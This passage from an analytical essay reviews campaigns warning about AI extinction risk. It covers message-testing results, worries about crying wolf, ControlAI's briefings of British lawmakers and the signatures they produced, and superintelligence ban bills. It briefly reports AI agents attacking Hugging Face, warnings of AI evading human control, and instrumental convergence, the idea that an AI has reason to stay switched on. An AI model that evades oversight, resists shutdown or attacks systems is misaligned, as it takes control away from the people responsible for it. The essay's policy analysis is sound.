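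By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, so at least some of them acted on their stated willingness. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more likely to act when the harm was happening now and when it affected people they felt responsible for. It is hard to be angry about extinction in advance, particularly when it isn't clear who is to blame.

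Extinction ranked at the bottom in both tests, although they used different methods in different countries. The rankings above it differed almost entirely. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but well behind the environment in the British one. That week's news may also have influenced the answers, since concern about children surged in the British responses during a public argument over a chatbot that undressed people in photographs. A campaign that relied on either ranking would have to keep checking that it still held.

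Neither test shows that advocates should avoid mentioning extinction to officials. A minister needs to understand a danger well enough to ask their department about it, even if they don't feel angry enough to sign a petition, and neither test measured that kind of understanding.

### Has anyone tested the order?

No published study appears to have varied the order in which people hear a company's reassurance about AI and a warning about extinction, although Alfour's claim about unprepared audiences depends on that comparison. The order that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, with jobs or children first and extinction later, also seems untested. Both sides have theories about order, but their evidence is about single messages.

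The experiment would not be very difficult. Researchers could give one group the reassurance first and the warning three weeks later, and reverse the order for a second group. A third group would read both on the same day, and a fourth would read only the warning. Everyone would answer the same questions right after their last message and again several months later. If order matters in the way Alfour thinks, people who read the reassurance first should be less worried than those who read only the warning, and the difference should still be there months later.

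Such a study would need many people, because the effects are small. Alexander's readers were about 0.3 points more concerned after a month than before they started. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points, if answers on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5 (a guess), researchers would need roughly 2,500 people in each group, or 10,000 altogether, plus extra to replace those who drop out. Hoes and Gilardi recruited about that many.

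Even a good experiment of this kind would last only months, so it would reproduce the order of the messages but not ten years of meetings with lobbyists.

### Crying wolf

In 2023, some people who feared extinction from AI worried that the warnings might have succeeded too soon. Famous scientists had signed the extinction statement, politicians had staked some of their reputation on it, and journalists were giving the impression that disaster was close. But many people in the field thought dangerous AI was more than ten years away, and perhaps twenty or thirty.

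Suppose they were right about that. By 2028, AI would have brought some benefits and a fair amount of ordinary harm, but not human extinction. People would remember 2023 as a slightly embarrassing episode, much as many remember *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book about the exhaustion of the world's resources. Politicians who had taken the warning seriously would be reluctant to do so again, just as the most dangerous period was beginning.

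The people who raised this problem wanted campaigners to continue, but to say clearly that nobody knew when the danger would arrive and to avoid gloating about having won the argument. They also suggested that campaigners cooperate with researchers who study AI's present harms, since those researchers would look right if disaster was slow to come, and both groups could support outside evaluation, licensing and liability.

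Others doubted that anyone would look silly. They expected AI to keep doing impressive things, which would make a warning from 2023 seem more relevant ten years later. One of them took the rapper Snoop Dogg's reaction to recent progress as a sign of how the wider public would eventually feel. The reply was that impressive products might make the problem worse. People would enjoy using them, see no catastrophe, and conclude that the pessimists had nearly kept something wonderful from them.

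How much credibility a speaker should lose after a quiet decade depends on how likely he said disaster was. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade and that it has no chance. After ten quiet years, her confidence in the first view should fall only from 50 to about 47 per cent, because a quiet decade was the most likely outcome under that view too. If the speaker had said 90 per cent, her confidence should fall to about 9 per cent. Most people don't calculate like this, and a headline such as "AI could kill us all within ten years" leaves out the probability they would need.

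Polls so far show little sign of a lasting loss of credibility. Concern did fall after the publicity of 2023, but this could have happened either because people felt the warnings were a false alarm or because they simply forgot them. Its later recovery is easier to explain if people forgot than if they had stopped believing the speakers.

The alarms of late 2026 are a harder test because some of them gave near-term dates, whereas Hawking's 2014 warning gave no date by which it could be proved wrong. Christiano and Amodei described only what might happen within months, but many people will remember the dates and forget the qualifications.

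False alarms about some other dangers do seem to cause harm. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes in the United States kill and injure more people in areas with a history of more false warnings. But residents of those areas hear many warnings and can learn how often the forecasters are wrong. People could not build up a similar record for extinction warnings, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

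Covid-19 is a less direct comparison, but it shows that attention can fade even when people don't doubt the warning. The pandemic happened, so nobody could reasonably accuse those who had predicted it of crying wolf. Governments negotiated a Pandemic Agreement and strengthened the international health rules. Then life returned to normal, and much of the money and political interest went elsewhere before the reforms were in place.

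## What has direct campaigning since 2024 achieved?

In late 2024, staff at the campaign group ControlAI began writing to British legislators they had never met to ask for meetings about AI and human extinction. The group had previously run short campaigns on the Bletchley Park summit, the EU's AI Act and deepfakes, partly to get funding, Alfour says. By May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed a strongly worded statement on the risk, although people in AI policy had warned that politicians weren't ready to hear about extinction or superintelligence and would never sign one.

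### From a cold email to a signature

García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians who already had an interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to every parliamentarian worked better than she had expected. When they didn't answer, she wrote again, because she thought a reply depended mostly on her email being at the top of a crowded inbox at the right moment.

A briefing lasted about 45 minutes. After showing the 2023 extinction statement, she explained that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and so don't really understand how they work. She pointed out that the makers of bridges, medicines and aircraft have to show that their products are safe before anybody uses them. She also brought newspaper articles, which lawmakers often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 87 per cent of Britons wanted developers to prove their systems safe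 before release. Then she asked the lawmaker to support the campaign publicly and to suggest a colleague she could meet. ControlAI hopes that supporters will speak publicly about the danger and then act in Parliament, for example by calling a debate or proposing an amendment.

She gave little weight to compliments, because parliamentarians are polite even when a meeting has wasted their time. Instead, she counted signatures, introductions and offers to host events.

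Most of the campaign's numbers come from ControlAI or people who work with it. The exception is the December 2025 figure, which TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) took from the Guardian.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 70 | UK parliamentarians García Martínez had briefed, a third of whom signed |
| December 2025 | over 100 | UK supporters |
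| February 2026 | 112 | UK supporters, when ControlAI had briefed over 150 UK lawmakers |
| March 2026 | 279 | lawmakers ControlAI had briefed in all countries |
| May 2026 | 125 | UK supporters, after more than 160 meetings |

"Lawmakers" here includes members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, who account for 32 of the 125.

Some supporters signed by email or before their meeting had started, so the February figures do not show that about 75 per cent of meetings succeeded. Among politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it, about 48.5 per cent signed, according to lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 supporters probably signed without being persuaded at a meeting. Neither rate includes legislators who never answered the emails,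 who may have been less interested or more sceptical.

### What the briefers found

García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mostly used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so few offices have anyone with time to study AI. Several parliamentarians had heard about AI's benefits from technology firms' lobbyists. García Martínez did not test their knowledge, but her account supports Alfour's claim that lawmakers lack information.

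It gives less support to his claim that persuading them is the easiest step. One parliamentarian told ControlAI that if a company were developing an unacceptably dangerous system, its board would stop it. A staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and that the recipes weren't very good. Others felt that a country that couldn't get videos of suicides off the internet had no hope of managing something as powerful as superintelligence. Some assumed that a machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against anyone.

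These people had just heard the warning, and they questioned whether it was true or whether anyone could act on it. García Martínez had replies, such as asking whether boards always prevent harm. But about half of the people ControlAI tried to persuade still didn't sign.

### What is a signature worth?

The statement they signed has three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. A legislator can agree that they said this without sharing their fear. The second supports specialised AI for science and medicine, then says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". This is the statement's strongest claim, and it doesn't mention extinction. The third says the UK should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI, so a Labour MP who signs is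 asking the government to do what it had already promised.

The statement is therefore good evidence that ControlAI has informed these legislators. It is weaker evidence that they believe AI might kill everyone.

A critic on LessWrong, replying to Alfour's essay, counted about 35 of the House of Commons' 650 MPs among the 112 supporters. The critic looked up what five of them had said about AI and found that one, Ben Lake, had given a speech about its dangers and the need for global cooperation. The other four had said nothing the critic could find, or had commented only on matters such as deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. That same month, 33 MPs had signed a parliamentary motion about chatbots that encourage emotional attachment, so getting about 35 to sign something critical of AI may not be very hard. The critic doubted that any MP had the risk of an AI takeover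 among their top five issues.

ControlAI's side replied that the essay had made a narrower point, that experts were wrong to say extinction was too far outside the Overton window for politicians to discuss. The campaign is clearly right about this, because more than a hundred politicians signed the statement with no apparent damage to their careers. But Alfour's essay also criticises people who test AI models or do more cautious policy work. As the critic pointed out, politicians' willingness to sign a statement doesn't show that asking them to sign is more useful than that work.

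Alfour told another commenter that he wants a sequence of political actions that anyone can verify, each harder and more important than the last. This is a reasonable standard for the campaign, which had only begun to meet it by early 2026.

### Faster than other campaigns?

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest and cheapest they had found. They disclose an obvious conflict of interest, since ControlAI staff helped found their group and ControlAI commented on their draft. They also recommend that people give it more money.

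Their best comparison is with Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to support a particular climate and nature bill. It recruited 246 of them in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI recruited 125 in sixteen months, or about 94 a year, with roughly three staff working on the UK Parliament and no contacts at the start. Zero Hour also started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, whereas few politicians had heard of superintelligence when ControlAI began.

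The result is less impressive if we count only MPs, who can change the law more easily than peers. ControlAI signed up about 46, or 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the EU, signed up 87 MPs in its first twelve months, though it had a rich chairman, a sympathetic press and 61 per cent of the public already on its side. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion on climate change, and Britain had a binding climate law three and a half years after the campaign started.

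Young campaigns may also seem to grow quickly because the people who are easiest to recruit sign first. ControlAI gained about eight supporters a month in its first year and about five a month over the next five months. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) was still reporting "more than 125" supporters. Growth may have slowed only because staff had turned to other work, but the slowdown doesn't fit Alfour's expectation that support would grow faster over time.

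ControlAI briefed the prime minister's office, but lgonza and a co-author found only about one documented meeting between ControlAI and a minister, while AI companies and their allies had hundreds.

### Two debates, an amendment and a bill

Some supporters did take harder steps. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two short debates on superintelligence. According to the House of Lords Library, Lord Fairfax linked the first to a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous AI that might evade human control. In the second, three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath began by thanking ControlAI for its support, then asked what the government was doing about an international moratorium on superintelligence.

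The peers who spoke early in that second debate disagreed about a moratorium (Hansard, 2026). Hunt cited Mary Warnock's committee on embryo research, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. He argued that Britain could similarly agree on rules for superintelligence before anyone built it. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding regulation "our only hope", and the Bishop of Hereford agreed that there was no other safe way forward. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term with Donald Trump in the White House. Lord Tarassenko thought it unenforceable and wanted a commission on the ethics of superintelligence instead. Lord Stevenson didn't want the government to suppress superintelligence at all.

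None of the six treated the subject as science fiction, a big change from the Lords committee of 2018. They all knew about the danger but still disagreed about what to do. More briefings on extinction wouldn't have settled whether a moratorium could be enforced.

The technology minister Liz Lloyd rejected the proposal, arguing that Britain could best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Five days later, Baroness Berger, who also supports the campaign, asked when superintelligence might arrive, and a government whip replied that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Hansard, 2026).

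In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and colleagues from several parties proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill that would have let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. ControlAI helped draft it, and its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* suggests it could have become the first law anywhere to define superintelligence. Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar "kill switch" in the Lords, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. He had chaired the 2018 committee and assured the House that its members weren't of the school of Elon Musk, but ControlAI now lists him among its supporters. He, at least, came to accept some of the argument he had earlier set aside, once the technology had changed.

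The government rejected the kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

On 8 September Sobel went further and introduced a bill, also drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Offenders could face large fines or prison. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This definition describes what people fear, but a regulator would find it hard to apply because someone would have to judge what a system could do before it existed. The bill therefore also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources and inputs that developers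 could use to build superintelligence. How well the bill worked would depend largely on which precursors the government chose.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban and to pursue a treaty during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the government refused to back the bill. ControlAI had 93 supporters at Westminster in May. The signatories may not all be among those 93, but if most were, the campaign lost surprisingly few supporters when it asked for something much more drastic.

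That is the best answer to the critic on LessWrong. Sobel had joined the coalition, and he later proposed the amendment and then the bill. Events also helped, as OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was in the news that same week. When this happened, people who had signed in 2025 already had a campaign, a draft law and a sponsor to turn to. Finding out how unusual Sobel is would be fairly easy, because Hansard is searchable and somebody could check what all 125 supporters said about AI before and after they signed.

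Bills of this kind rarely become law. Sobel's was due for its second reading on 13 November, and Mondaq didn't expect it to get much further. The government did say it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. Andrea (2026), ControlAI's summary of its own results, says this work led to a series of parliamentary hearings. The witnesses included the heads of ControlAI and MIRI and two leaders of the Future of Life Institute. Unlike private briefings, hearings let legislators question people on the record, but none of the witnesses named here is an obvious sceptic.

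In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff. lgonza and their co-author report that only 18 of the people it had met by the spring of 2026 were members. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House bill would also pause work on any AI system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new government department had enough staff and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

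These bills go well beyond what ControlAI wanted. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, had shared a different draft with congressional offices from both parties. That draft would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). So it's hard to say how much credit or blame his group deserves for the Sanders and Casar bills. Both bills went to committees in a Republican-controlled Congress. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford had counted three other serious bills (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would have a new regulator evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

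### What changed the prime minister's mind?

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI might improve itself without human direction. He promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails he wanted countries to agree on. They cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit, but he didn't propose a ban.

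The letter of 11 September had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency for an international agreement on superintelligence, and in July Sobel had wanted AI safety on its agenda. But Burnham gave other reasons for his alarm. He cited a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and had concluded, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control it. He also mentioned a recent cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry, in which there was evidence of AI assistance. He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days before. He found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since he took office in July, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

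This is awkward for Alfour, because in the discussion of his essay, government AI institutes were one of the main examples of organisations that avoid talking about extinction. Yet the prime minister quoted one of them to explain why he was worried. The institute had technical staff, access to the companies and a direct route to the prime minister, while ControlAI's support came mostly from backbenchers. Those backbenchers may have made it easier for Burnham to take the institute seriously, but nothing he said shows this.

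### Is persuasion really the easy part?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested how far argument changes the minds of well-informed people. For several months, 169 forecasters estimated the risks facing humanity over the next century and tried to persuade one another. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events in the near future. They had incentives to argue well and exchanged millions of words.

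The AI experts and superforecasters barely converged, and their largest disagreement was about AI. The median AI expert ended up giving a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Both groups had plenty of information, so if people were generally easy to persuade once they knew the arguments, the two groups should have ended up much closer.

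Lawmakers may be easier to persuade than forecasters because fewer of them have an opinion to defend and they don't have to settle on a number. A 0.38 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, so a superforecaster and a worried expert could both have sincerely signed ControlAI's statement. They might disagree about a worldwide ban, which could cost a great deal if the danger turned out to be small. This would explain why ControlAI collected signatures fairly easily and why the government still said no to the bill.

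Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts gives Alfour more support. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. The experts who were least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned. If many specialists don't know a basic part of the argument, it's unsurprising that MPs don't either. A minister who asks a random expert for advice may get an answer from someone who has never considered it.

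But the survey can't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. And 78 per cent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so most of them accepted the general warning without knowing the concepts that form part of the argument for it. Legislators who sign after a single briefing could be doing much the same.

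### A book, a letter, marches and videos

Other campaigners have tried to reach many more people. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. A commenter on Alfour's essay cited the book against him, noting that many important people seemed to have read it and that little had changed. Alfour has a different objection to books, that reading one takes far more of a lawmaker's time than a briefing.

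The following month the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Miotti notes that its signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, a former adviser to Barack Obama. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who had all signed the 2023 statement about extinction, didn't sign this one. Within a year legislators in London and Washington had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, though by then several frightening incidents had given them other reasons to act.

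About 300 people joined PauseAI's London march, a small number for a British protest. The group had more success with a letter in August 2025, in which 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety. Their complaint was narrower than extinction risk and was directed at a specific company.

Some campaigners, such as Akshyae Singh, train people to make videos about AI. ControlAI has worked with established creators on 14 videos, for channels with more than 20 million subscribers in total, though subscribers don't watch everything a channel publishes. It also gives people tools for writing to their representatives. British users had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that these brought in between five and ten of the 125 supporters. That is about one supporter for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with one for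 about every two briefings. But the emails take ControlAI's staff much less time, and MPs know that the senders can vote.
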